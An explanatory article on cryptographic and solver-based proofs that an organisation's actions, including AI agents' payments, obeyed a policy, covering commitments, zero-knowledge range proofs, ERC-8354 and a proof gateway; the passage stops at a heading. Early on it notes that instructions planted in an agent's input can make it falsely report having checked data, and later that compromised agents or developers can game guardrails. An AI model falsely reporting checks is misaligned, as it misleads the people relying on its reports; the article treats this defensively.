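# Proofs of policy compliance for regulators and counterparties: what they show and what they keep private

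## What is proved, to whom, and what stays hidden

A compliance proof gives an outsider checkable evidence that an action obeyed an organisation's policy. The policy is the organisation's own set of rules for its actions, written so that a machine can apply them, such as a spending limit for a purchasing program or a formula for picking tax returns to audit. The organisation often wants to convince the outsider while keeping the policy, the details of the action, or both private. It can offer a cryptographic proof, a signed statement from secure hardware, or the output of a program that reasons about logical constraints. These differ considerably in what they hide and in what the outsider has to take on trust.

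The idea grew out of automated decisions in government. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) starts from computers that select taxpayers for audit, approve loans and grant visas. It argues that publishing the rules behind such decisions helps tax cheats adapt to them. A person facing an audit also still cannot tell whether the agency followed its published rule or an official singled them out. The paper proposes that the agency prove it decided every case under rules fixed beforehand, even if the rules themselves stay secret.

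Much of the recent work concerns AI agents, programs that use language models to pay, trade and operate other software on someone's behalf. *ERC-8354*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain (a shared public ledger that also runs programs), compares such an agent to a corporate expense card (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026). The card network tests every purchase against fraud rules that neither cardholder nor merchant sees, because "a published fraud rule is a published evasion guide". Without a proof, the merchant must trust that the network applied any rule at all. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a similar problem between agents. Today an agent either sends its peer the raw data or replies in prose that it has checked the data itself. An attacker who plants instructions in the agent's input can make it give that reply without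 checking anything.

### The policy, the legal rule, the action and the facts

In this invented example, a firm's AI agent buys supplies. A legal rule (an obligation set from outside the firm by law, a regulator or a contract) requires a person to sign off on any payment above $100,000. The firm's own policy is secret and stricter. Version 1 lets the agent pay up to $80,000 without sign-off. At noon, the firm switches to version 2, which lowers the limit to $60,000. At 12:30, the agent pays a supplier $70,000 without sign-off.

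The payment is the action. The facts about it are the amount, the time and the missing sign-off. The firm's software works from a record of those facts, and that record may be inaccurate. Applying a policy to an action gives a verdict, usually allow or deny. Version 1 allows this payment and version 2 denies it. The firm complied with the legal rule, since $70,000 is below $100,000, but it broke its own policy.

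What a proof should hide depends on who checks it. The supplier already knows the amount of the invoice it sent, but the firm wants to hide the limit, because a supplier who knew that invoices up to $80,000 go through without human review could price or split its invoices to fit. In Gopalakrishna's case study, the amount is the sensitive item. A trading agent has to show that a retail client's order is under a known cap, but the agent checking the cap does not need the size of the order, which is personal data.

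### Regulators and counterparties

A regulator can demand documents and punish a firm that withholds them. Kroll and colleagues build on this power. In their scheme, if someone challenges a decision, a court can compel the agency to hand over the policy and the inputs, and can check whether they are the ones the agency fixed earlier. They also cite a US rule of civil procedure that lets a court presume that missing electronic records were unfavourable to a party that deliberately let them disappear. A regulator with such powers can accept a proof in routine cases and demand the documents when something looks wrong.

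It may still want evidence that a machine can check. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) starts from the European Union's AI Act, which classes many industrial uses of AI as high-risk and requires evidence of compliance. The paper cites Volkswagen, whose software behaved differently under emissions tests than in ordinary use, as a warning about what an audit can miss. It proposes proving narrow technical facts, for instance that an approved model produced a given output from approved data, and leaving auditors to judge whether those facts satisfy the law. In a draft on the Ethereum standards site, regulators check a proof about each transaction's screening without seeing the underlying data.

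A counterparty, the other side of a transaction, can usually do no more than refuse to deal. It cannot make the firm open its files later, and the firm has good reason not to volunteer them, since the counterparty may be a competitor or may be bargaining over price. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a sales contractor whose client will pay her only if she has remitted the right taxes. She can prove that she has without revealing her sale prices, and that proof is likely to be the only evidence the client gets. An agent disadvantaged by a secret policy has even less evidence. Fatonie and colleagues concede that such an agent cannot tell whether a harsh rule was applied correctly or a fair rule was applied wrongly.

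### Four tools

A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of hidden data, so that nobody can later change the data unnoticed. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope. It is usually made with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string. There is no feasible way to find a second file that gives the same string. The purchasing firm takes the text of version 1, appends a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the result. To open the commitment, the firm gives the text and the number to an inspector, who repeats the hash and checks that it matches the published value.

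Without the random number, an outsider who knew the policy's format could hash every limit from $1,000 to $100,000 in steps of $1,000, a hundred tries, and see which result matched the commitment. Fatonie and colleagues therefore require a random number for any set of rules simple enough to guess. A commitment cannot force its owner to open it. If it stays unopened when it should be opened, observers can tell that the owner misbehaved, but not whether the owner refused to open it or sealed nonsense in the first place.

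A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the textbook example, a colour-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball, which look the same to him. The prover wants to show him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or not at random, brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. She can see the colours, so she answers correctly every time. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds in this way. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. Soundness means that a cheating prover with a false statement almost always fails like this. The verifier learns nothing about which ball is red, because he already knew the right answer to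 each question and could have written out the whole exchange alone. The formal definition of zero knowledge, as Gopalakrishna gives it, uses the same test: someone without the secret could have simulated everything the verifier saw.

Practical systems remove the back-and-forth between prover and verifier by replacing the verifier's random choices with a hash of the exchange so far. The proof is then a file that anyone can check. In Gopalakrishna's system, a proof that a hidden 32-bit number is below a threshold takes up 608 bytes. One ordinary cloud processor generates it in 6.2 milliseconds and checks it in 1.0.

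Soundness in such systems depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve, which may turn out to be false. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US government's newer post-quantum standards. They did not name the schemes. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from an NSA warning that same week that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's older guidance already specified larger curves. Gopalakrishna's proofs use a 256-bit curve. If that curve were broken, a prover could forge proofs of false statements, but the amounts would stay hidden,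 because the system's commitments conceal their contents even from a reader with unlimited computing power.

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Suppose the constraints are that a payment is above $100,000, nobody has signed off on it, and version 1 allows it. Without a sign-off, version 1 allows only payments up to $80,000. No amount is both above $100,000 and at most $80,000, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means version 1 can never allow a payment that breaks the legal rule. If the limit were $120,000, the solver would return "satisfiable" with a counterexample, such as a payment of $110,000. Kroll and colleagues describe the same reasoning in model checking, a way of verifying software in which a counterexample exposes a bug and, if none exists, the property holds. A solver can also check a single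 payment. In both cases, an outsider needs the constraints to repeat the calculation, and so has to read the policy.

An attestation comes from an enclave, an isolated area of a processor or cloud machine that can measure and report the code running inside it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. When a program loads, the platform records a hash of its code. After the program produces an output, the platform signs a document containing this hash and a hash of the input and output. The verifier checks the signature, computes the expected code hash from the published source, and confirms that the input and output match. In the paper's system, the published program is a guardrail, a filter on what an AI agent may say or do, and the agent itself enters the enclave as secret data. The purchasing firm could similarly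 load its secret limit into a published payment checker. The supplier would then know which checker ran, if it trusted the platform. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such evidence as proof of safety, because a guardrail can make mistakes and a malicious developer can learn to trick it.

### The basic statement

The simplest claim about a secret policy has this form:

> I know a policy P that matches commitment C, and P allows action a.

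The commitment C and the action a are public. The policy P is private, and so is r, the random number that went into the commitment. In symbols, the prover shows that it knows a pair (P, r) such that

Commit(P, r) = C and P(a) = allow.

A public policy can also be combined with secret facts. Kroll and colleagues hide the policy, the inputs and the outcome. The agency makes a separate commitment to each and proves that the policy applied to the inputs gives the outcome. The legal rule is public in every case.

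| Evidence | Policy | Action and facts | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof, as in Fatonie and colleagues | Secret | Public once the action goes ahead | Mathematical assumptions |
| Zero-knowledge proof, as in Gopalakrishna | Public | Amount secret | Mathematical assumptions |
| Zero-knowledge proof, as in Kroll and colleagues | Secret | Secret | Mathematical assumptions |
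| SMT solver's answer | Visible to whoever repeats the check | Visible to whoever repeats the check | The solver, and a faithful translation of the policy into logic |
| Attestation, as in Jin and colleagues | Guardrail public, agent secret | Visible to the user | The hardware or cloud platform |

The public part of a working system needs more than C and a. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) includes the agent's identity, a hash of the request, a hash of the circumstances, an identifier computed from the policy's code and version, a single-use number and a time. Each item blocks a particular abuse. Without the identity, for example, one agent could borrow another's proof, and without the request hash, a proof about a small payment could authorise a large one. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy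 AI* (2026) adds the key for checking the proof and a fingerprint of the proof system's settings. *ERC-8366*, a proposal by the developer junbeomlee, is closest to the purchasing firm's case. The owner of some funds registers a spending policy as a commitment, and a contract releases the money only against a proof that the payment satisfies the policy, whose price cap can stay private.

The firm can prove the basic statement about the $70,000 payment for the commitment to version 1, where it is true, but not for the commitment to version 2. A supplier who receives the version 1 proof learns that a policy matching that commitment allows the payment, but cannot tell from the proof alone that the firm dropped the policy half an hour earlier. Fatonie and colleagues point out that a policy of "always allow" would also have passed. If the amount is secret, the proof concerns the amount inside the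 commitment, which Gopalakrishna stresses may differ from the amount in the firm's books. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández likewise separate evidence that a request was permissible from evidence of what the agent then did. A supplier who sends enough invoices may also work out the limit from the verdicts, even if the cryptography is strong.

### Five views of what outsiders should accept

People who take these gaps seriously disagree about which evidence is good enough.

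- An organisation may keep its policy secret, provided that it commits to the policy beforehand and proves that each action obeyed it.
- The rules should be public and only the facts of each case private, so that outsiders can judge the rules for themselves.
- The organisation should write its policy in formal logic and let a solver check each action against it.
- Attested hardware should run the check, because it can handle ordinary software at far lower cost than a mathematical proof.
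- Whatever else the organisation supplies, an inspector must be able to read the policy.

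## The case for proving compliance with a secret policy

Some rules work only as long as the people they apply to do not know them. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples. Insider traders who knew which patterns a regulator's software flags would avoid those patterns. People who trade in images of child sexual abuse could slip past detection software more easily if they knew how it worked. In 2015 the head of research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York defended the secrecy of the Fed's bank stress tests by arguing that banks that knew the details could get around the tests.

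Outsiders still have good reason to want more than the operator's word. In 2013 a Treasury inspector general reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had used keywords such as "tea party" to select applications for tax-exempt status for closer review. Critics accused it of bias against conservative groups. An agency in that position cannot clear itself by publishing its selection rules, because that would help people commit tax fraud. Bamberger and colleagues add that a report from an official watchdog may not settle the matter either, since part of the public does not trust the government to audit itself. They use the term "verification dilemma" for the choice between revealing far more than is needed to prove a claim and revealing nothing, which gives others no reason to believe it.

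### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues propose a solution they call procedural regularity. An authority has this property if it announces one set of rules beforehand and applies it consistently to every case. When the rules are secret, the authority announces a cryptographic commitment to them instead of their text.

Publishing the rules does not establish procedural regularity, because a taxpayer may still suspect that an official singled her out. To remove that suspicion, the tax agency would have to show how it applied the rules to particular returns, which contain private financial data. Source code is of limited help because most citizens cannot read it, and experts often fail to predict what a program will do. In machine learning, the code shows only the training method, and the rule that decides cases is learned from the data.

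The agency commits to its policy before the tax returns come in, and each decision then carries a proof that the committed policy, applied to that person's data, gives that result. An official who wants to audit a political opponent would have to write a policy that selects the opponent without having seen the return, and the same policy would apply to everyone else. That is much harder than privately asking the audit department to do it, and it leaves the abusive rule in a sealed file that a court may later open.

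The best argument for proving compliance with a secret policy does not depend on secrecy being good. Even an agency that publishes everything lacks an easy way to show that it followed its own rule in a particular case. A proof provides one, and it lets the agency keep the rule secret where it has a reason to.

Kroll and colleagues extend the method to some properties of the rule itself. For example, a lender could prove that its credit formula does not use an applicant's race. They acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a policy good, and that a formula that does not use race may still discriminate through other data.

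### Random choices and the visa lottery

Audits, airport searches and lotteries often choose people partly at random, and officials can use that randomness to hide favouritism. An official can repeat a draw until a friend's name comes up, and the final draw will look like any other.

The remedy is to make the draw repeatable. A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches one short number, the seed, into a long series of numbers. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the series exactly, but nobody without it can tell the series from random numbers. The fairness of the draw then depends only on how the agency picks the seed.

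Suppose the agency chooses a secret number s and commits to it. Afterwards, someone rolls dice in public to produce a second number p. Case i gets the score

score(i) = F(s, p, i),

where F is the generator, and the agency audits the cases with the highest scores. It cannot steer the result, because it fixed s before anyone rolled the dice. Taxpayers cannot work out their scores either, because s stays secret, so nobody learns in advance that it is safe to cheat. For each case the agency can prove that the score came from the committed s, the public p and the right case number.

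Kroll and colleagues apply their tools to the US diversity visa lottery, in which the State Department draws applicants at random from countries that send few migrants to the United States. A programming error gave applicants reason to doubt the draw in 2011. It took about nine in ten winners from the first two days of a month-long application period, and the department voided that year's results in May. To make the lottery procedurally regular, the department would first commit to the list of applicants, so that officials could not add or drop names once they knew the seed. It would then settle the seed in public, rank the applicants by score, and give each of them a proof that their place in the ranking follows from the committed list and the seed, without making anyone's application public.

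The lottery is an easy case, because only the applicants' data needs to stay private. The selection program can be public, so experts could test it before the draw and catch an error like the one in 2011. If the program were secret too, the proofs would show only that the department had run the faulty program as written.

### Why not rely on legal promises?

A firm could show its policy to the other side under a confidentiality agreement, but the other side might break that agreement. Bamberger and colleagues give the example of TargetSmart, a political data firm. According to its 2018 complaint, TargetSmart gave source code, client information and contract terms to an investment firm that had approached it about funding and mergers. The investment firm turned out to represent TargetSmart's main competitor and allegedly passed the material on, in breach of its agreement.

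Non-disclosure agreements offer compensation only after the damage is done, and only if the victim can prove the breach. They do not bind third parties who receive the secret later, and some buyers, venture capitalists among them, refuse to sign them. Companies also use "clean rooms", where a few representatives of the other side may view sensitive files, but those people cannot forget what they have read. The same problems arise when a supplier reads a customer's spending limits. The supplier may keep them confidential, as promised, and still price its next offer with them in mind. A neutral third party could read the policy instead, but Bamberger and colleagues consider that expensive and risky, since one outsider then holds all the secrets.

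They sketch a two-step procedure for the IRS. First, a review board designs a public test for selection rules. It might restrict the keywords that a rule may use, or run the rule on a sample of cases and look for bias. Then every audit comes with a proof that a rule which passed the test selected that taxpayer. In the notation of the basic statement, with x for the taxpayer's data, the agency proves that it knows a policy P and a random number r such that

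Commit(P, r) = C, Test(P) = pass and P(x) = audit.

This is a stronger claim than procedural regularity because the public has a say in what the hidden rule may look like, but it shows no more about the rule than the test checks.

The procedure works only for rules and data in an exact digital form, and both sides must agree beforehand on what to prove. A cryptographic commitment can show that a file has not changed, but it takes audits, existing records or the threat of a perjury charge to show that the file is the one relevant to the case.

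Bamberger and colleagues limit their argument to rules that have a legitimate reason for secrecy, and they describe a case in which secrecy was not justified. From 2011 New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to analyse DNA mixtures in criminal cases. The office called the program proprietary and refused to show the source code to the defence. In 2016 a federal judge found no legitimate proprietary interest in withholding the code and required the office to hand it over under a protective order. Courts usually defer when the government claims secrecy for security reasons, so few such cases come to light. A convenient proof system could make this worse if agencies used it to defend secrets they should not have. In *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022) built a proof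 of concept that keeps the software hidden in criminal cases. They also examine how the existence of such a mechanism might affect cases in which nobody uses it.

### What an ERC-8354 verdict proves

The most detailed current design for proofs about secret policies is ERC-8354, the draft Ethereum standard modelled on the corporate expense card. Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, in *Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts*, the forum post that introduced it in July 2026, lay out the process in five steps:

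1. An AI agent proposes an action, such as a payment.
2. The organisation's policy engine, which runs outside the blockchain, applies the secret rules to it.
3. If the rules allow the action, the engine produces a zero-knowledge proof.
4. A program on the blockchain, called the guard, checks the proof.
5. If the proof is valid the action goes ahead, and otherwise the guard refuses it.

The agent never holds the rules, so an attacker who takes over the agent cannot get them from it. This design is the reverse of junbeomlee's ERC-8366, where the untrusted agent makes the proof itself.

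Fatonie and colleagues later reported that the text had been added to the repository of Ethereum standards. In late August 2026 it was still marked "Draft" there, and it cannot become final until two other unfinished standards that it depends on are final.

A verdict consists of nine public fields, and the proof is valid only for the exact values in them.

| Field | What it holds | What could happen without it |
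|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's identity number | One agent could use another's permission |
| Domain | The organisation whose rules apply | Approval under one organisation's rules could count under another's |
| Policy root | A hash that fixes the registered policy commitments | The engine could invent a policy on the spot |
| Action commitment | A hash of the exact action | A proof for a small payment could release a large one |
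| Executor | The only address that may use the verdict | An observer could copy the proof and use it first |
| Expiry | The time at which the verdict lapses | An old permission could resurface months later |
| Nullifier | A single-use number | One proof could release the same payment twice |
| Decision | Allow or deny | A proof of refusal could pass for a permission |
| Policy kind | The reason for the decision | Every refusal would look the same |

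The policy root is a single hash that stands for the whole registry. The registry arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes them together in pairs until only the root remains. Any change to an entry changes the root, and a short list of hashes is enough to show that a given entry is in the tree.

The policy engine must prove four things about its private inputs, which are the rules P, the policy's version number n and the details of the action:

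1. The hash of P appears in the tree under the policy root, at the place for this domain and version n.
2. The details of the action, hashed together with the domain and the agent, give the action commitment A.
3. The rules P, applied to the action and the agent, give the stated decision.
4. The nullifier equals H(domain, agent, A, counter), where H is a hash function and the counter goes up with each of the agent's actions.

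Fatonie and colleagues require the proof program to compute the decision from the rules rather than accept it as an input. Otherwise, the engine could enter "allow" as the decision and prove only that it had done so.

Proving these four things is not enough if the guard then carries out a different action. Fatonie and colleagues therefore have the paying contract recompute A before it releases any money. The contract must use the blockchain, recipient, amount, attached data and counter of the payment it is about to make, and may not take A from the caller. If the agent has changed the recipient since it obtained the proof, the recomputed A differs from the one in the proof and the contract stops the payment.

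The executor field protects the proof from theft. An Ethereum transaction usually waits in a public queue before it takes effect, so an observer could copy the proof inside it and submit that proof before the rightful user does. A guard could check who is calling, but other contracts might accept the copied proof without that check, so the proof itself has to name the executor. The executor can still let somebody else submit the transaction by signing the verdict, which changes only who pays the network fee.

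To stop repeats, the guard records the nullifier of each verdict it accepts and rejects that nullifier from then on. The engine may not choose the nullifier freely, because it could then make several for one payment, and each would look unused. The counter still allows legitimate repeat payments. If the firm owes a supplier two identical sums, the two payments have different counters, commitments and nullifiers.

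The ninth field, policy kind, separates three kinds of refusal. A rule may forbid the action, there may be no rule that permits it, or the engine may have been unable to apply the policy. The code that the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site publishes with the draft illustrates the first with a recipient on a list of blocked addresses, and the second with one missing from a list of approved addresses. The guard doesn't pay in any of these cases, but an agent's owner would respond differently to each. The engine can also prove a refusal, and the agent can show its owner the proof.

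### The $70,000 payment

Suppose the purchasing firm keeps its agent's money in a contract with such a guard, and the supplier's invoice for $70,000 arrives at 11:30, half an hour before the policy changes. The engine takes version 1, finds that $70,000 is within the $80,000 limit, and proves the four statements. The guard checks that the decision is "allow", the right executor is calling, the verdict has not expired and its nullifier is new. It then checks that the registry accepts the policy root and that the proof is valid. If any check fails, the whole transaction is cancelled and the money stays in the contract.

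The supplier sees the payment, the nine fields and the proof. It learns that one of the firm's registered policies allows this payment. The $80,000 limit stays hidden, provided that the firm hashed a random number in with the policy. The supplier also gains some protection, because the firm would find it hard to argue later that its agent had no authority to pay.

At 12:30 version 2 is in force, so the engine applies the $60,000 limit and returns "deny". The verdict is that a rule forbids the payment if the firm wrote the limit as a prohibition on larger payments, or that nothing authorises it if the firm wrote the limit as a permission for smaller ones. The guard refuses the payment either way. However, the firm's engine still has version 1 and could make a valid proof from it. Whether the guard would accept that proof depends on the registry, which may accept a replaced version for a grace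 period.

The payment amount is always public in this design because the payment is made on a public blockchain. A firm that wanted to hide the amount as well as the policy would have to pay another way.

### An interpreter or a circuit for each policy

Most zero-knowledge systems prove that a calculation gave a certain result. The calculation must be written as a circuit, a fixed set of arithmetic equations that connect inputs to outputs. The verifier holds a short verification key specific to that circuit.

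A firm could compile version 1 directly into a circuit, with the number 80,000 written into the equations. Proofs would be quick, because the circuit would contain only what version 1 needs. At noon, however, the firm would have to compile a new circuit with 60,000 in it, issue a new verification key, and then install a new verifier on every blockchain where its agents operate. Fatonie and colleagues, who have in mind screening rules that change weekly, regard this as disqualifying.

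They therefore require a policy interpreter. Its circuit reads the rules, including the firm's limit, as private data instead of having them built in, checks that they match the registered commitment, and applies them. When the firm changes its limit, the policy root changes but the verification key stays the same. Proofs are slower because the interpreter must handle every sort of rule that any policy might use. Fatonie and colleagues argue that this is fair, because the slower proofs fall on the organisation with the secret policy, while everyone else avoids constantly replacing keys.

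*Enforcing Policy with a Circuit*, a vendor's essay, favours compiling each policy into a purpose-built program. The vendor does this whenever someone writes or updates a policy. Its system places a gateway between the agent and the outside world, and compiling each new version is less of a burden when one gateway checks everything than when many independent blockchains do.

A fixed interpreter also lets the supplier study one public program, or hire someone to study it, and rely on the result however often the policy changes. The supplier does have to make sure that the program is right, because an interpreter that ignores the rules and always returns "allow" would produce valid proofs too. In their July post, Fatonie and colleagues recommended that organisations publish a machine-checkable proof that the interpreter matches a readable definition of the policy language. The draft standard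 suggests only a signed public record of who wrote and reviewed the interpreter, and describes that record as a claim others can contest. The organisation can also replace the interpreter, ostensibly to fix a bug, and so change the meaning of every later verdict. Fatonie and colleagues advise outsiders to treat an unannounced replacement as if the organisation had withdrawn its policy.

The published code does not yet demonstrate the central claim. Fatonie and colleagues write that the reference circuit enforces the rules on the action commitment, the nullifier and the executor. Their description does not mention checking that the policy is in the registry or applying the policy to the action, the steps that would show that the agent obeyed a secret rule. The guard's tests use a stand-in for the proof verifier. The draft also gives no proving times, although an agent must wait for its proof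 before it can act and cannot act at all while the policy engine is offline.

Proving compliance with a simple secret policy should be fast. Gopalakrishna's system takes a few milliseconds to prove that a hidden amount is below a public limit, and proving that a public amount is below a hidden limit is much the same calculation. An interpreter that handles long and varied policies is unlikely to be as fast.

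### Two prototypes and a commercial product

In *The Aegis Protocol*, Adapala and Alugubelly (2025) report a median proving time of 2.79 seconds for a more general system, but they assumed this figure and generated no proofs. They simulated up to 1,000 agents and drew the proving times from a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with parameters set to give a median of about 2.79 seconds, in line with published benchmarks. Their other headline result, that none of 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, comes from the same simulation, in which attackers never changed their approach after a failure.

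Aegis also differs in hiding the agent's internal state rather than the policy. Adapala and Alugubelly compile each policy into its own circuit, and their security analysis assumes the attacker has a description of that circuit, so the policy is effectively public. In their worked example, an agent may handle data only if its clearance, from 1 to 4, is at least as high as the data's classification. Both numbers are public and the equations don't use the private state, so a verifier could compare the two numbers without any proof. The policy proofs also rest on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. An attacker with such a machine could forge evidence of compliance, even though they could not read the messages, which Aegis protects with encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

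AgentProof, a small prototype by the developer dvelton, produces real proofs, and anyone can generate one in a web browser. Each proof covers a whole session instead of a single action. The private inputs are the policy and the log of everything the agent did. The verifier gets a commitment to the policy, a Merkle root that fixes the log, and one bit showing whether the agent complied. As in ERC-8354, the rules enter the circuit as data, so one circuit works for many policies. Because the check covers a log of past actions, it can handle rules about their order, such as a ban on sending email after opening a confidential file, but it can't prevent violations.

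dvelton is frank about the limits. The proof does not show which model the agent used, what its instructions were, or that it ever ran the policy. An agent that knew nothing of the policy would pass if its log happened to comply. For an outsider who cares only about conduct that may be good enough, as long as the log is true. The prototype is also unsafe for real use. Its proof system needs a one-time setup that generates secret numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. dvelton used a test setup and warns against relying on it.

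ICME Labs sells something close to the full idea. Its launch text describes guardrails for AI agents at $0.10 a check. A customer writes a policy in ordinary language, and ICME translates it into formal logic. An SMT solver then checks each proposed action against the translated policy, and a zero-knowledge proof accompanies the answer. According to ICME, the proof lets an outsider rely on the solver's answer without reading the policy. ICME also says its guardrails protect against "over 99.9% of edge cases", but it gives no measurements. In *Pre Flight*, ICME sensibly instructs agents to go ahead only on an explicit approval and to treat every error as a refusal.

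*Pay with confidence* (Duffy and Shadab, 2026) describes the product in use in a payment system that Solv Labs built on Amazon's cloud. Duffy runs Solv Labs and Shadab co-founded ICME. They say that a regulator or counterparty can check a proof in under a second without seeing the policy or the payment details, and that a whole payment takes less than four seconds. Their system has processed payments that the policy approved or sent for review, but they mention outright refusals only in unit tests, which check a piece of software in isolation. ZenML's *Verifiable and Auditable AI Agent Payment Processing with Hardware Attestation* points out that the post is joint marketing by the two companies and Amazon staff. No independent measurements confirm its figures.

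It is also unclear exactly what ICME proves. The company names Jolt Atlas as its proof system. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) presents the system as a way to prove that a machine-learning model produced a given output. A solver that searches for a contradiction among logical constraints is a different kind of program. Neither the launch text nor the post with Solv Labs explains how ICME gets from proving a model's output to proving a solver's result, so a supplier who accepts such a proof is trusting the company about what it covers.

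## The case for public rules and private facts

A supplier who receives a proof about a secret policy does not know what the policy requires. If the rule is public, everyone who checks the proof knows what "compliant" means and can object if the rule seems too lax. The firm hides only the facts of the case, such as the amount of a payment.

Making the rule public and keeping the facts private suits a verifier that set the rule, such as a regulator or an insurer, because it already knows the rule and often doesn't need the details of each case. Gopalakrishna also argues from European data protection law, which limits the use of personal data to what a purpose requires and calls for technical measures to enforce that limit. Sending the amount of an order to an agent that needs only a yes or a no goes beyond the purpose, even if the agent promises to ignore the amount.

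Publishing the rules also protects the organisation that applies them. *ERC-8262*, a proposed Ethereum standard for anti-money-laundering checks, warns that "opaque compliance algorithms invite regulatory skepticism and legal challenge" (DROO, Bloo and colleagues, 2026).

### Proving that a hidden amount is under a public cap

Suppose the $100,000 rule comes from the company that insures the purchasing firm against payment fraud. The insurer wants evidence that no payment above $100,000 goes out without sign-off, but the firm does not want to reveal what it pays each supplier. The firm therefore has to prove that the $70,000 payment is under the cap without revealing the amount.

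The firm starts with a Pedersen commitment, which, unlike a plain hash, allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. To commit to an amount v, it picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = vG + rH.

G and H are two fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Points on the curve can be added, and vG means G added to itself v times. Computing vG from v is quick, but the system is sound only if recovering v from vG, known as the discrete logarithm problem, is infeasible.

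C reveals nothing about the amount, because for every possible amount there is some r that gives the same C. To open C as a different amount, the firm would have to know which multiple of G equals H, and finding that multiple is again a discrete logarithm problem.

Adding two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two amounts, and subtraction works the same way. The insurer can therefore take the public cap and compute

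D = 100,000·G − C = (100,000 − v)G − rH.

D is a commitment to the headroom, d = 100,000 − v, which here is $30,000. The insurer computed D without knowing the payment or the headroom. The firm then gives two range proofs showing that v and d each lie between 0 and 2³² − 1 (about 4.3 billion).

It needs both proofs because arithmetic on the curve wraps around, like hours on a clock, at a prime number q with 76 digits. If the payment were $110,000, the headroom d would be −10,000, which wraps around to q − 10,000. That is far above the permitted range, so the firm could not prove the statement about d. But the proof about d alone would allow a negative payment. An amount of −$50,000 leaves headroom of $150,000, which is in range, and a fake entry with a negative amount could cancel out a real payment in a running total. The proof about v rules out negative amounts, so the two proofs together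 show that v is between $0 and $100,000, inclusive.

The simplest way to build a range proof is to write the number in binary. The firm commits to each digit separately and proves that each is 0 or 1 without showing which. For $70,000, the digits equal to 1 stand for 65,536, 4,096, 256, 64, 32 and 16. The insurer multiplies each digit's commitment by its place value, adds the results and checks that the total equals C. Thirty-two binary digits can only represent a number from 0 to 2³² − 1, so the amount must be in that range.

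Gopalakrishna wrote this version in about 300 lines of Python so that people could read and audit it. A 32-bit proof is 28.3 kilobytes and takes 749 milliseconds to make. A method called Bulletproofs combines the checks on all the digits into one short argument, which cuts the size to 608 bytes and the time to 6.2 milliseconds. Doubling the number of digits to 64 adds only 64 bytes.

### The proof gateway

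Gopalakrishna's proof gateway, from August 2026, uses these proofs between AI agents inside one company. In the case study, the client's order is for $7.35 million, and the second agent checks a cap of $10 million.

The rules are in a registry that gives each one's version, limit and owner, and the company's governance team signs every entry. Without the signature requirement, an agent under an attacker's control could register a rule with a very high limit and produce a valid proof that it had complied. The gateway checks the signature when someone publishes a rule and again each time it reads one.

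For each request, the gateway issues a single-use number and ties it to the order, the two agents and the version of the rule. A small program next to the order data commits to the amount and makes the proof, hashing all those details into it so that it can't be used for any other request. The gateway, which contains no language model, checks the proof and then adds an entry to a log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one. The amount appears in neither the proof nor the log. The gateway blocks any order without a valid proof, and agents must have no other way to place one.

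The timings come from a single logged run on a virtual machine with one 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon core and 4 GB of memory. Gopalakrishna presents the Bulletproofs figures as those for a threshold check, but in the detailed results they are for one range statement. A check against a cap needs two range statements, so its figures should be up to twice as high. Combining the two statements in one proof reduces the increase. At 64 bits, the combined proof is 736 bytes, compared with 1,344 for two separate proofs.

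Gopalakrishna timed only one complete run of the case study, which used the slow Python version and took about 1.5 seconds. The claim that the fast version is quick enough for live use relies on adding up the times of its parts. The claim is still safe, because verifying each range statement adds only about a millisecond, and the total of about 14 milliseconds for two statements fits within the 10 to 50 milliseconds that Gopalakrishna allows for an agent's call to a tool.

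Eleven adversarial experiments tested whether the system rejects what it should. An honest proof passed, as a baseline. The proving program refused to make a proof for a $12.5 million order. The gateway rejected proofs with one altered bit or two swapped digits, and it rejected valid proofs that an attacker replayed with a different single-use number or a different version of the rule. The registry rejected rules with no signature or the wrong one, and an edit to an old log entry broke the chain of hashes. Finally, a cheating prover put a 2 where a binary digit belonged and failed in all 2,000 random attempts to forge the proof that it was a 0 or a 1.

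These tests would catch careless programming, such as a forgotten check. They give little evidence of security against a skilled attacker, since random guesses fail against almost any working proof system, and Gopalakrishna describes the forgery test as a check on the code rather than a proof of security. The gateway also lets a network observer see which rule an agent invoked and how often, and a burst of order-cap checks shows that the company is trading. Gopalakrishna links the proof to an attestation in order to tie the committed amount to the one in the company's books.

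### The EU identity wallet

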